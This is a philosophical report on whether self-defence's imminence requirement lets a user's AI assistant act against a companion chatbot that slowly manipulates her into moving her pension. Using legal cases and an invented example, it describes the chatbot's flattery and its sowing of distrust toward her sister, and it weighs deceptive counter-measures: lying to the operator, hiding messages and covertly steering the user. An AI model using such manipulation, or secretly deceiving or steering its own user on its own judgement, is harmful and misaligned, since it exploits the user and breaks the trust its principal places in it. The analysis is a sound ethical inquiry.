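# Imminence and Defence Against Slow AI Influence Campaigns

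## Defensive harm and slow influence: the basic ideas

Self-defence is the use of force or other harm to stop an attack. Harming people is ordinarily wrong and often a crime, but almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts self-defence as an exception. Many accounts in law and moral philosophy limit this exception to imminent threats, meaning those that the attacker is about to carry out or has already started to carry out. A man with a raised knife poses an imminent threat, while someone with a grudge that might turn violent next spring does not.

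The imminence condition is easy to apply to a knife attack, but its meaning is much less clear when the threat is a series of friendly messages. People now hold long daily conversations with AI systems, and such a system could influence someone a little each evening for weeks, until she does something she would never have done at the start. She may also have her own AI assistant, which can see this happening and could push back. If pushing back means doing something that would normally be wrong, how soon may the assistant start? Philosophers developed the relevant concepts for physical attacks, such as those with fists and grenades, so this section begins with those cases.

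### An ordinary attack

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) opens with a case in which Attacker, jealous of Victim's success, is trying to kill him. Victim can save his own life only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. Nearly everyone thinks it is permissible for him to throw it. Attacker is liable to this harm, the grenade is a proportionate and necessary response, and the threat is imminent.

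A person is liable to defensive harm if he has lost the right not to suffer it, usually by posing an unjust threat. This is different from saying that harming him does more good than bad. Killing Attacker saves one life and ends another, so it produces no surplus of good. Victim may kill him because Attacker has, in these circumstances, no right that Victim refrain. Attacker therefore has no complaint, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back. In the well-known trolley case, by contrast, an engineer can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one workman. If he may do so, it is because this is the lesser evil. The workman has done nothing and keeps his right, and the good at stake must be much larger than the harm to him to outweigh that right.

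Theorists dispute what makes a threatener liable to defensive harm. The culpability account requires him to be blameworthy. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that even a blameless threatener is liable if he will violate the victim's rights unless stopped. Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka take a middle position, which requires him to be morally responsible for the threat. For Otsuka, that means he must be of sound mind, in control of his actions and aware that they are dangerous. Attacker is liable on all of these views. A chatbot is a harder case because it is doubtful that it is responsible for anything or has rights to lose, but the people who run it can meet Otsuka's conditions. Their distance from the victim does not obviously exempt them from liability. Suppose Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison and Andy shoots them at Victim. Annabel and Annika seem morally on a par with Andy,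 although some theorists hold that only the direct threatener is liable to lethal force.

A person who is liable to some defensive harm is not liable to unlimited harm. If Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only with a flamethrower, Victoria has to take the slap. Proportionality requires that the harm a defender causes not be excessive relative to the harm it averts. McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which applies to harm done to people who are liable to some harm, from wide proportionality, which applies to harm done to people who are not, such as a bystander whom the defender's grenade would also hit. Wide proportionality is far stricter. Victim may kill Attacker to save one life, but he may kill the bystander only if he is saving considerably more than one.

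Necessity is the condition that no less harmful response would protect the defender well enough. If Victim could stop Attacker just as surely by breaking his arm, using the grenade would be wrong, even though it is proportionate to a murder. Harder cases depend on what counts as "well enough". If killing Attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving Victim and breaking his arm has a 0.1 chance, killing probably counts as necessary. If breaking his arm has a 0.7 chance, perhaps it does not. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, is more generous to defenders and thinks they need to consider a milder means only if it promises at least as good a defence. On his view, an innocent person facing a culpable aggressor need not settle for a taser and a 99 per cent chance of survival when a gun would make survival all but certain. On any version of the condition, the comparison covers only options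 that the defender actually has. A trapdoor that Victim has no evidence of does not make his grenade unnecessary.

That leaves imminence. Most American states, according to Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, write it into law as a requirement separate from necessity. An Illinois statute, for instance, allows force that a person reasonably believes necessary against someone's "imminent use of unlawful force". The two conditions can come apart. In a Florida case that Allhoff discusses, a drunken passenger advanced with a knife on a taxi driver named Smiley, who was still in his seat and could have driven away. Smiley shot him dead. The attack was imminent but the shooting was not necessary, and Smiley's conviction for murder rested on the duty to retreat that Florida law then imposed. The opposite combination is the troublesome one for slow influence: a person might have to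 act now to be safe from something that is still some way off. (Writers also disagree about what exactly has to be close at hand, the attack or the harm it will do.)

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Changing someone's mind is not generally an attack, and people often want their friends and advisers to do it. Rational persuasion is influence through honest reasons, which the other person is free to weigh and reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the person ends up authentically endorsing their new belief.

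Coercion is the opposite extreme from this. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Locking someone in a room is physical coercion. A robber who says "your money or your life" uses volitional coercion, because the victim still acts, but only to avoid the harm. A threat, unlike an offer, proposes to make a person worse off if she refuses, and philosophers have debated for decades what baseline "worse off" should be measured against.

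Manipulation lies somewhere in between, and no definition of it satisfies everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten things Irving might do to change Tonya's plans. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Some theorists say that such tactics bypass her reasoning, others that they trick her into a faulty belief or feeling, and others that they put pressure on her that falls short of coercion. Each account has trouble accounting for at least one tactic on the list. If manipulation has to be hidden, as Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold, then nagging does not qualify, because it is done openly. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, uses the neighbouring ideas of rational persuasion, deception and coercion to delimit manipulation, and elsewhere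 in the same book he denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture it.

As a working definition, manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person, or by exploiting or bypassing her judgement, rather than by giving her reasons.

AI systems raise an extra difficulty about intent. Software that tries out messages and keeps whichever ones bring in money could end up guilt-tripping people without anybody having meant it to. Some philosophers count this as manipulation, but only in a looser sense. The question is easier on Michael Klenk's account, because he takes manipulation to be influence that disregards whether the method shows the target any reasons, and a machine can disregard that as thoroughly as a person can. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, instead defines AI manipulation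 as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her.

A slow influence campaign is a connected series of attempts to influence one person, over days or weeks, towards a result that no single message would bring about. The later messages work because of what the earlier ones did, so a shop that sends the same advert forty times is not running a campaign in this sense. Romance scams are the familiar example. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) describes them as exploitation in stages, in which the fraudster constructs an identity and builds intimacy before the fraud. An experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) followed the same order. Participants dealt with an AI partner and a human partner for seven days, came to trust the AI partner more on several measures, and then received a request to download an app, which few people would do for a stranger on the first day.

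Slow influence can work through messages that each look harmless. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, yet across many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same story until the person finds it hard to consider alternatives. They offer this as an illustration, not a finding. They also warn against inferring harm from repetition alone, since people also learn and take comfort from repeated conversations, so an assessment has to consider where the exchange is heading.

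### Ana's case

This report uses the following invented example throughout. Ana has a pension and a sister who checks her finances. She also uses two AI systems. One is a companion chatbot she talks to each evening, whose operator profits if she moves her pension. The other is an assistant that acts for her and sees all the messages.

- Week 1: the chatbot and Ana make small talk.
- Weeks 2 and 3: the chatbot flatters her, and there are confidences.
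- Week 4: the chatbot sows doubt about her sister.
- Week 6: Ana makes a small payment.
- Week 8: the irreversible transfer.

If this is a campaign, the messages form a connected series aimed at getting the pension, and the chatbot is the campaign system. It works through affection and by making her suspicious of the one person likely to object. It never coerces her, as it would have if it had threatened to publish her confidences unless she paid.

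The details are made up, but the elements are not unusual. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a companion app on which some users formed romantic attachments to a chatbot, which in some cases became a way to sell them services or collect their personal data. According to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), companion platforms are developing ways to make money from users' conversations, for instance by limiting dialogue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also notes that one companion, Flourish, had no manipulative patterns, and concludes that such patterns are a design choice. That bears on liability, since operators choose the designs. None of this shows that a chatbot could persuade someone to give up a pension in eight weeks.

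### When may the assistant act?

In week 2 no harm seems imminent. Ana has lost nothing, nobody has asked her for anything, and the messages are ones that a good friend might send. If an assistant took harmful defensive measures at this point, it would seem to be attacking without provocation. By week 8 the harm is clearly no longer remote. But Ana has now had weeks of affection from the chatbot and a month of doubt about her sister, and she may no longer listen to the assistant. So the threat may become plainly imminent only when it is too late to stop. The weeks in between are not obviously better times to act, because in week 4 she still has all her money, and in week 6 she has parted with only a little of it.

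Defensive force can come too late to prevent a physical harm that has not yet occurred, though this is unusual. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Helen Frowe, Adversary has been slowly poisoning Victim for several weeks, and Victim has now swallowed a lethal dose for which there is no antidote. Victim is still alive, but force against Adversary can no longer prevent the death.

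In week 2, the assistant cannot be sure that a campaign is under way, but this uncertainty is only part of the problem. Even if the assistant had the operator's plan, complete with dates, the transfer would still be six weeks away, and it would still be an open question whether the imminence condition allows harm to prevent it.

Imminence matters little for much of what the assistant might do. Counter-influence is anything it does to weaken the campaign's effect on Ana, including telling her truthfully that the chatbot's operator makes money if she moves her pension. Such a warning gives her a reason and violates nobody's rights, so it needs no special excuse in week 2 or any other week. Imminence is a condition on defensive harm, so it matters most for counter-influence that would wrong someone if it were not defensive, such as feeding the operator false information about Ana's savings,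 hiding some of the chatbot's messages from her, or quietly working on her mood until she tires of the conversations.

It also matters who is wronged. A lie to the operator deceives a party that may well be liable. Covert steering manipulates Ana, who has threatened nobody and in that respect is more like the workman on the track than Attacker. The steering may be wrong even if it is for her own good. In one version of the Tonya story, she has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as plausible that he does nothing wrong on balance, but also that there is still something wrong in what he does, since it would have been better to help her without manipulation.

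Several theorists hold that one may not use force to defend a person who validly refuses the help. A similar limit might apply to what the assistant may do for Ana, who may well refuse its help in week 8. Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent, and if so, it can presumably invalidate a refusal too. But if the assistant discounted every refusal on that ground, Ana would have no way to refuse its help.

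## What "imminent" means

Lawyers and philosophers use "imminent" in at least four senses. All of them cover a man with a raised knife, but they differ on distant threats that are certain to occur and on attacks whose effects come late. A slow influence campaign can have both features.

### Closeness in time

On the plainest reading, a threat is imminent if the violence will come very soon. The American criminal lawyers Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott describe imminent violence as violence that the defender reasonably believes to be "almost immediately forthcoming". This reading does not specify a limit in minutes or hours.

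The Alaska Court of Appeals applied this reading to a man who had good reason to think that someone was going to kill him. One night in June 1991, an acquaintance named Buu badly beat Xi Van Ha, a Dillingham fisherman, on the boat where Ha worked. Buu left, came back with a hammer, and chased Ha onto the next boat, screaming that he would kill him, until a friend of Ha's took the hammer away. Ha lay awake all night with a rifle and went looking for Buu the next day. Before he found him, an acquaintance urged him to let the matter drop, and Ha replied, "If he doesn't kill me today, he'll kill me tomorrow." Early that afternoon, Ha found Buu carrying groceries and fired thirteen shots at him from behind.

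In *Xi Van Ha v. State* (1995), Judge Mannheimer upheld the trial judge's refusal to let the jury consider self-defence. He accepted that Buu was violent, held grudges and came from a family with a reputation for carrying out threats, and that a reasonable person in Ha's position would therefore have feared death. But he wrote that harm is not imminent just because it is inevitable, and that a person who reasonably expects an enemy to kill him some day may not hunt the enemy down.

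Nobody knew when Buu would strike next, and it could have been that same afternoon. What Ha lacked was any sign that it was about to happen. He had plenty of signs the night before, when Buu was swinging the hammer at his head. So in practice closeness in time is partly a demand for evidence. Ha could rely on everything he knew about Buu, including the beating, but not on perceptions that terror or a head injury had distorted. The test is what a clear-headed person with his knowledge would have believed. (Courts have reasoned in a similar way about battered women who killed sleeping husbands, as in North Carolina's State v. Norman.)

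Ha also argued that he had no real alternative, because he thought going to the police would be useless. Mannheimer doubted this, since Ha had been free for half a day to talk to his skipper and his friends. He added that even if Ha had no alternative, that would not show that Buu was about to attack. On this reading, a defender with no other options must still wait until an attack is imminent.

That result is much harder to accept in an example from LaFave and Scott. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him at the end of the week, and the captive's best chance of escape is to kill the kidnapper early in the week. The captive's death is still days away, but once it is close he may be unable to prevent it. LaFave says the test should be how soon the captive has to respond, not how soon the kidnapper will strike. In a case that Mannheimer discusses, an Arizona court conceded that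 it might have to relax the imminence requirement for such a captive. It refused to do so for the defendant, Buggs, who had got away from a pool-hall fight with gang members, taken a pistol from a friend and gone back to shoot at them.

### Force needed on the present occasion

The Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for state criminal laws, gives an answer similar to LaFave's. Section 3.04 allows a person to use force that he believes is "immediately necessary" to protect himself against unlawful force by someone else "on the present occasion". The immediacy requirement applies to the defender's response, so the attack need not be seconds away as long as he expects it on the same occasion.

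In a comment that Allhoff quotes, the drafters explained that they had deliberately avoided the word "imminent". Their example is an assailant who leaves to summon reinforcements. He is not about to hit anyone, but if the defender lets him go, he will return with overwhelming numbers. The defender may therefore disable him now, provided there is good reason to think it necessary. If closeness in time were the test, the defender might have to let him leave.

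It is uncertain how far this wording has changed the law. Allhoff gives seven states as examples of those that follow the Code, though he thinks the phrase "immediately necessary" still hints at imminence. He lists Hawaii both among these states and among those that require imminence separately. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-304* is clearer, and accepts that the threatened harm need not be "imminent" in the old common-law sense. Arizona is also one of Allhoff's seven states, but the judges in Buggs's case insisted on a need to prevent "immediate harm".

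Nebraska's Supreme Court split over the point in the case of Mark Schroeder, a 19-year-old prisoner who shared a cell with three others. One of them, Gary Riggs, had a reputation for violence and made Schroeder gamble until he owed about $3,000. Riggs threatened to sell the debt to another prisoner and make Schroeder a "punk", meaning a prisoner who has sex with other prisoners. Schroeder and the two other cellmates asked in writing to have Riggs moved to another cell. The next night, Riggs said he might walk in his sleep and "collect some of this money". At about 1 a.m., while Riggs slept, Schroeder stabbed him in the back with a knife made from a table knife.

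Schroeder asked for a jury instruction on choice of evils, a defence for people who do harm to avoid a greater harm, and the trial judge refused. In *State v. Schroeder* (1978), Justice Boslaugh upheld the refusal for the majority. He accepted that Schroeder could not retreat, and that a jury could have found that he expected Riggs to rape him that night. But he read "present occasion" as essentially the old imminence requirement, perhaps slightly relaxed, and Riggs had only made a threat and gone to sleep. Boslaugh saw "a very real danger" in legalising preventive assaults with deadly force in response to threats alone. The majority found the case difficult, however, and reduced Schroeder's sentence of two to three years to one year.

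Justice Clinton dissented, quoting the drafters' comment. He pointed out that the threat was for that night and that nobody could expect Schroeder to stay awake all night, every night, waiting for Riggs. The makeshift knife might also have been useless if Riggs were awake. Clinton thought a jury should have decided whether the stabbing was necessary on the present occasion. Justice White agreed and would have extended the instruction to the more serious charge of stabbing with intent to kill.

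Clinton seems to have the better argument about wording. If "present occasion" means what "imminent" meant, the drafters' change had no effect and their own example gets the wrong result. The majority's worry is still reasonable, because the man in the example is already an assailant when he goes for help, while Riggs had not yet touched anyone that night. Neither opinion explains where an occasion ends. One night in a locked cell is a fairly clear case, but if Riggs had said "some time this month", it is hard to know what Clinton would have counted as the occasion.

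### The last window of opportunity

States argued about early defence long before there were model penal codes. On 29 December 1837 British forces destroyed the Caroline, an American ship they suspected of helping a rebellion in Canada. The American secretary of state, John Forsyth, demanded an explanation. According to *The case of Alexander McLeod*, a history of the affair, the lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada defended the attack as necessary self-defence. In 1842 Daniel Webster, by then secretary of state, wrote to the British envoy Lord Ashburton that such a claim required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

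*Evaluating the "Imminence" of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Hayward, 2017) treats this correspondence as the origin of the doctrine that a state may use force before it is attacked. Webster's formula combines closeness in time with necessity and sets an extreme standard for both. Read literally, it would prohibit anticipatory self-defence by any government that had even an hour to deliberate.

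Since then, the argument has largely been about two kinds of early defence: pre-emptive defence, against an attack that is about to begin, and preventive defence, against an attack expected later. Shooting Buu on his way back from the shop was preventive. It would have been pre-emptive if Ha had shot him as he came forward with the hammer. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, reports wide support among scholars for a right of pre-emptive self-defence, although state practice is inconclusive. Almost all states and scholars reject preventive self-defence against vague threats that have not materialised.

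When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, for instance, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it. According to Hayward, the Council did so because no attack on Israel was imminent, and it did not rule out all first strikes. The United States was more permissive in its 2002 security strategy, which called for action against "emerging threats before they are fully formed". Bakircioglu (2009), in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law*, calls this a radical departure from the system of collective security. People do not always use the labels consistently. The Arizona judges, for example, called Buggs's shooting a "preemptive strike", but it was preventive by the definitions above.

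Some scholars and a few states think that imminence between states should depend on more than the date of the attack. They also consider how likely and how grave it is, and whether peaceful means could still stop it. On their view, as O'Meara explains, the timing element becomes the last window of opportunity, which is the latest time at which a defence would still work. LaFave's captive fits this well. If his only chance to get free is on Tuesday, the threat counts as imminent on Tuesday, even though the killing is due on Saturday. But he may not act on Monday if Tuesday would do just as well, so the window restrains him as well as helping him. (Finding the last workable day when nobody is sure of the odds is a calculation in its own right.)

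According to O'Meara, the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations, adopts the "last window of opportunity" standard. The standard suits cyber attacks because they can do their damage almost as soon as they are launched, so a government that waits for the launch may have waited too long. Hayward disputes the objection that such attacks come without any warning, which would leave no window to use. He argues that defenders may detect an attack well before the attacker runs the code, and that they are more likely to detect the kinds of cyber attack that would count as armed attacks. The decision-maker then has to judge when the last chance to stop the attack will pass, or whether it has passed already.

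The main objection to the last window is that it permits too much. O'Meara warns that it could be abused, especially if the window can fall long before the attack and the attack's timing is no longer a separate limit on the defender. Suppose a government fears that its neighbour may attack in ten years, and the neighbour is about to move its weapons underground, where no bomb can reach them. The government's last chance to destroy the weapons is now. A strike now would be preventive defence by any ordinary standard, even if the threat were called "imminent", because the feared attack is still ten years away.

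Ha's case raises a related problem. He could not know when Buu would come for him, so he could have claimed on any quiet afternoon that it might be his last chance to defend himself. The window also tends to close earlier for weak defenders, so they would be allowed to strike sooner. That may be fair to them, but it puts anyone they have misjudged at risk.

It helps to require that the attacker has already committed to the attack. O'Meara distinguishes preparatory actions, such as planting a weakness in a network for possible later use, from actions that indicate a committed future attack. Only the latter suggest imminence. This requirement would rule out the strike on the neighbour, who has decided nothing. It would not so clearly rule out Ha's shooting, because Buu had shouted his decision. O'Meara admits that the distinction is easier to describe than to apply, and that governments have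 to avoid acting either too early or too late.

### Imminence of the attack and imminence of the harm

Mannheimer's opinion sometimes refers to imminent harm and sometimes to an imminent attack. The difference doesn't matter in Ha's case, because a hammer blow injures immediately. To separate the two, Steinhoff imagines that someone is about to shoot you with a painless ray gun that will have no effect on you for ten years and will then kill you. The attack is imminent, but the harm is ten years away.

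It would be absurd to make the victim wait ten years until the harm is imminent, because by then the shot will be long past and there will be no attack left to stop. Steinhoff concludes that the attack has to be imminent but the harm does not. He adds that people naturally say they defended themselves against an attack, while "I defended myself against the harm" sounds odd.

Steinhoff's reading allows for delayed harm but is strict in other respects. Following German law, he holds that an attack is imminent only if the aggressor has shown an intention to attack immediately. The attack must also be real, so a reasonable but mistaken belief is not enough. That is more demanding than Alaska's test, which a reasonable belief satisfies, or the wording of the Model Penal Code, which refers only to what the defender believes. On Tuesday, in Steinhoff's view, LaFave's captive is not facing an imminent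 attack on his life, though he may well be suffering an ongoing attack on his liberty. Steinhoff thinks force against distant threats can sometimes be justified, but on different grounds and with tighter limits.

In the ray gun example, the attack is easy to identify because pulling a trigger is a single act at a single moment. With malicious software, an intruder gets into a system, later runs the harmful code, and the damage may appear later still. O'Meara notes that victims often notice only the effects. Requiring the attack to be imminent does not help much until we know which act is the attack. If it is planting the software, the attack may have ended months before anything breaks. If it is running the code, the planting was preparation, and the attack is not imminent until someone is about to run the code.

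### The four readings in Ana's case

Suppose the chatbot's operator has wanted Ana's pension from the beginning and her assistant has good evidence of this, so only the timing is in question. The table gives the earliest week in which each reading of "imminent" could allow defensive harm. That harm would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

| Reading | Earliest week | What that depends on |
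|---|---|---|
| Closeness in time | Week 8, or week 6 for the small payment alone | How soon is "very soon", and whether a small loss is serious enough |
| Force needed on the present occasion | Week 4 or week 8 | Whether the campaign is one occasion or each evening is a separate one |
| Last window of opportunity | Perhaps week 4, possibly as late as week 8 | When counter-influence would stop working, and whether the operator is committed |
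| Imminence of the attack | Week 1, 4, 6 or 8 | Which messages make up the attack |

If "imminent" means close in time, defence is allowed later than under the other readings, with little room for argument. The assistant would have to wait, as Ha would have had to even if Buu had told him the time in advance.

The present-occasion reading could allow action in week 4 because the chatbot is driving away Ana's sister. Removing a victim's ally can be just as effective as fetching allies of one's own, as the assailant does in the drafters' example. If the eight weeks form a single occasion, the assistant can argue that it has to act before Ana loses the one person likely to object. It could not argue this in week 2, when waiting would still be safe. But eight weeks is a long time to count as one occasion. Ana sleeps, works and sees other people between conversations, and the Nebraska majority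 would not stretch the phrase even to cover the hours until Riggs woke up.

The last window depends on facts the example doesn't give. Week 4 is right if Ana's suspicion of her sister will soon spread to anyone who contradicts the chatbot, including the assistant. If she would still listen in week 7, the assistant isn't justified in doing harm in week 4. If the assistant could get the pension company to hold the payment for a few days, the window might stay open into week 8. A more capable assistant would therefore have to wait longer, which is the reverse of the earlier point about weak defenders.

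If it is the attack that must be imminent, the answer could be almost any week, depending on what counts as the attack. It might be the final push for the transfer in week 8, with everything before that as preparation. The request for the small payment in week 6 could also be an attack, though only a little of her money is at stake. Or the attack might begin in week 4, when the chatbot starts to undermine her trust in her sister. The loss would then come four weeks after the act that helped cause it, much as the ray gun's victim dies long after the shot. On the broadest view, the whole connected series is the attack, so it has been under way since the small talk of week 1 and the assistant never has to show that anything is about to happen.

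But the comparison with the ray gun is imperfect, because once the ray has hit its victim, nothing more needs to happen for him to die. The doubts that the chatbot raises in week 4 will not move the pension by themselves. The chatbot has to send more messages, and Ana has to make the transfer, which she could refuse to do until the end. This counts against treating week 4 as a completed attack with a delayed effect, and in favour of treating it as one step in an ongoing attack, or as preparation for one. Steinhoff's demand for a visible intention also makes the week 1 answer harder to defend, because small talk does not show an intention to attack anyone. The assistant would have to learn of that intention from another source, such as the operator's plans.

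International lawyers have a similar dispute about cyber campaigns. Most hostile cyber operations are too minor to count as armed attacks by themselves, and the question is whether a connected series from the same source can add up to one. O'Meara finds support for adding them up among scholars and in some recent state practice, but does not regard it as clearly established law. Even if Ana's assistant could add up the chatbot's messages in this way, it would still need to know how many are enough, and in week 1 it would have very little to add up.

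## Why imminence is required, and whether necessity could replace it

Courts have not always required a frightened person to wait until an attack is imminent before using force. Ferzan, in *Defending Imminence* (2004), cites an 1870 Kentucky case in which the court suggested that a man in continual danger might kill his enemy "whenever and wherever he gives him a chance". That rule could have helped Xi Van Ha's defence in Alaska. By 1882, however, Kentucky judges were denying that self-defence entitles anyone to hunt down an enemy, and American law has largely followed that view since.

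If force is necessary, it is not obvious why the attack must also be imminent. Some writers think it need not be, and treat imminence only as a sign that force is necessary. Others think imminence marks the point at which the other person becomes an aggressor, or at which the state can no longer help. Steinhoff puts force used before an attack is imminent under a separate justification with tighter limits.

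All of them are arguing about justification, which makes an act permissible. A person who is merely excused acted wrongly but is not to blame, for instance because years of terror had impaired her judgement. The difference matters to helpers because, as Ferzan explains, other people may come to the aid of a justified defender, and her attacker may not resist. Ana's assistant is such a helper, and it could hardly use Ana's state of mind as its own excuse.

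### Imminence as evidence of necessity

Paul Robinson, an American criminal law theorist, gives his own version of the example of the captive who is due to die at the end of the week. The kidnapper brings him food every morning, and the captive could kill him on any of those visits and escape. In a passage Ferzan quotes, Robinson argues that the captive may act "as early as is required to defend himself effectively". He finds even the Model Penal Code's "immediately necessary" too strict, because it might make the captive wait until the morning of his execution. Robinson grants that waiting gives the kidnapper a chance to change his mind, in which case nobody dies. But the kidnapper might also decide to kill a day early, and Robinson doubts that the captive should have to run that risk for the kidnapper's benefit.

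The argument has four steps:

1. The law permits self-defence so that people can protect themselves from unjust attack.
2. They should therefore be free to use proportionate force whenever nothing milder would protect them.
3. A distant threat usually leaves time for something milder, such as leaving or calling the police. Imminence is therefore good evidence that force is necessary.
4. Occasionally a distant threat leaves no milder option, and then force is necessary although the attack is not imminent.

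If imminence matters because it is evidence that defensive force is necessary, a court that insists on it in the exceptional cases where force is necessary before a threat is imminent gives the evidence more weight than the necessity itself.

Allhoff supports the argument by rereading the cases. Ha could have gone to the police, and Schroeder could have asked the warden for help after Riggs's last threat. Both defences therefore fail for lack of necessity, and the courts did not need to mention imminence. Allhoff thinks Schroeder should perhaps have won if he could have proved that asking was useless. But a case in which both conditions fail cannot show which of them matters, so Allhoff invents cases in which only one of them fails. In one, Carl is repairing the outside of a space station when his colleague Denise, who has vowed to kill him, moves to disconnect his tether. If she succeeds,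 he will drift away with two days of life support. He has a pistol and can stop her only by shooting first.

Surely Carl may shoot. But as with the ray gun, only the harm is delayed, so someone who requires only that the attack be imminent can accept the example. Allhoff's variation on the Model Penal Code's example is stronger. Albert is locked in a cell with a single bullet, and Bertha threatens to fetch a crowd to attack him. The attack is still some way off, but only shooting Bertha would save him.

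Another argument for the same view concerns fairness to slow defenders. Christopher, in *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement*, imagines a Western in which a peaceful sheepherder faces a gunslinger and has to let him reach for his gun first. In films the sheepherder wins anyway, but a real defender who gives his attacker a head start will usually survive only if he is much faster, and most attackers avoid victims like that. Christopher also asks why the law does not make people wait until the attack has begun. Presumably it would then be too late to defend themselves. The choice of imminence therefore rests partly on a concern for effective defence, and supporters of the rule cannot easily dismiss that concern when waiting for imminence is also too late.

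Relying on necessity alone is a problem because a person may need to use force against someone who has done nothing. Ferzan gives an example that she credits to Larry Alexander. Two friends, A and B, both carry guns, and B is having an affair with A's wife without A's knowledge. A is jealous, hot-tempered and quick on the draw, while B is slow. B reasonably expects that A's wife will eventually confess and that A will then kill him on the spot. B's only effective defence is to shoot A now, while A still thinks of him as a friend.

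Allhoff first answers that B could move to another state or ask for police protection, which is sensible advice but avoids the question. When he supposes that B has no other option, he accepts that B may kill A, because B need not wait for certain death. This is consistent, but very hard to believe. A has formed no hostile intention and wronged nobody. If liability depends on fault or responsibility, A has kept his right not to be killed. A supporter of the necessity view could avoid this result by adding that the target must be liable. Robinson does require an aggressor, although he counts anyone who contributes to the threat as one. But then necessity alone has not replaced imminence, since the defender must also show something about the target's conduct.

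Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Ferzan imagines that A is 30 per cent likely to try to kill B, and that B has a 70 per cent chance of stopping him by acting now. Later, A may be 70 per cent likely to attack, and B may have only a 30 per cent chance of stopping him. A rule based only on B's chances favours acting now, when A will probably never attack. B would improve his odds by putting A's life at risk. The American criminal lawyer Joshua Dressler adds that people, unlike tornadoes, can change their minds, and that the danger of error grows when someone predicts violence "well down the road".

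For such reasons, even critics of imminence find some use for it. Allhoff thinks the rule is best defended as a practical stopgap against people who are too quick to claim necessity. Christopher would keep imminence as evidence, so that its absence counts against a defender without settling the matter. Richard Rosen, another critic, has suggested that a court could do this by having the judge tell the jury that the danger had to be imminent, unless the defendant had first produced substantial evidence that the killing was necessary anyway.

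Suppose the assistant again has good evidence of the chatbot operator's plan, and is considering one harmful measure, feeding the operator false information about Ana's savings. On this first view, the assistant has to prove need, and in week 2 it cannot, because Ana still trusts her sister and would probably listen to a plain warning. It might succeed in week 4, but with the transfer still a month away it would have a lot to prove. It would need evidence that warnings had failed and that nobody else, such as the pension company, could stop the transfer, and it would have to show that waiting until week 5 or 6 to give the false information would be too late.

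### Imminence as the start of aggression

Ferzan draws a different lesson from the affair. She thinks self-defence is a right to respond to aggression, and that necessity limits this right but cannot create it. Her main comparison is with Dudley and Stephens, an English case of 1884. After twenty days in a lifeboat with almost nothing to eat, sailors killed and ate the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was already close to death. This was not self-defence, because Parker threatened no one. If he had lunged at Dudley with a knife, killing him would have been self-defence, even though it might have been no more necessary.

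The law also treats acts of necessity and acts of self-defence differently when it decides who owes compensation. In an American case, a shipowner reasonably kept his boat tied to someone else's dock during a storm, and the court made him pay for the damage to the dock. A person who shoots a gunman to save her own life owes his family nothing. Ferzan argues that we could not explain this difference if necessity were the whole justification for self-defence.

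Ferzan's next premise is that aggression requires action, and she thinks imminence is its actus reus, the conduct that a crime requires. Similarly, under the law of attempts, a person who only intends to commit a crime has not yet attempted it. Some American courts ask how close he came to completing the crime, while the Model Penal Code requires a substantial step that confirms his intention.

Ferzan argues that an intention to attack is not enough to justify self-defence. A newly formed intention is hard to tell from a passing fancy, it may depend on conditions that never arise, and the person can always drop it. Once he acts on it, he has broken the peace with his victim, and whatever the victim then does is a response. Without the requirement that an aggressor act on his intention, two hostile countries that each stockpile weapons in case of war could each claim a right to strike first,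 as a defence against the other's defensive preparations.

The captive is already the victim of a kidnapping, which continues for as long as the kidnapper holds him. Ferzan thinks he may kill the kidnapper if that is his only way to escape, even if the kidnapper has promised to release him for a ransom. The captive could therefore act early in the week even without a death threat, so the example supports the necessity view much less than it first seems to.

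Christopher describes a case that is awkward for Ferzan. Someone uses force against a person who has made no hostile move, and that person later confesses that he had been about to attack. Christopher finds it odd to condemn the defender only because an attack that really was coming had no outward sign. Ferzan can answer that the attacker might still have held back, and that until he moved, he had done nothing for the defender to respond to. This answer is more persuasive about a plan for next month than about an attack one second away. McMahan would not require a move. He thinks a culpable intention can be enough to make a person liable, and that it is then fair for that person to bear the risks of defence.

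Ferzan herself concedes that the imminence requirement is sometimes too restrictive. She discusses Robert Schopp's example of two hikers crossing a desert, both nearly out of water. One has repeatedly tried to kill the other, who has now sprained an ankle. The attacker overtakes him, holding a box of rat poison, and vows to poison the next water hole once he has filled his own canteen. The injured hiker has to stop him now or not at all. Ferzan would allow the injured hiker to kill him, because she judges that the vow, the earlier attempts and the ability to do harm together amount to aggression, even though the poisoning is still some way off.

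This large concession suggests that her argument supports requiring that aggression has begun, which can happen well before the final attack is imminent. She admits that it is hard to say how far the aggressor must have gone. Still, the requirement rules out shooting the unsuspecting friend, the case that caused so much trouble for the necessity view.

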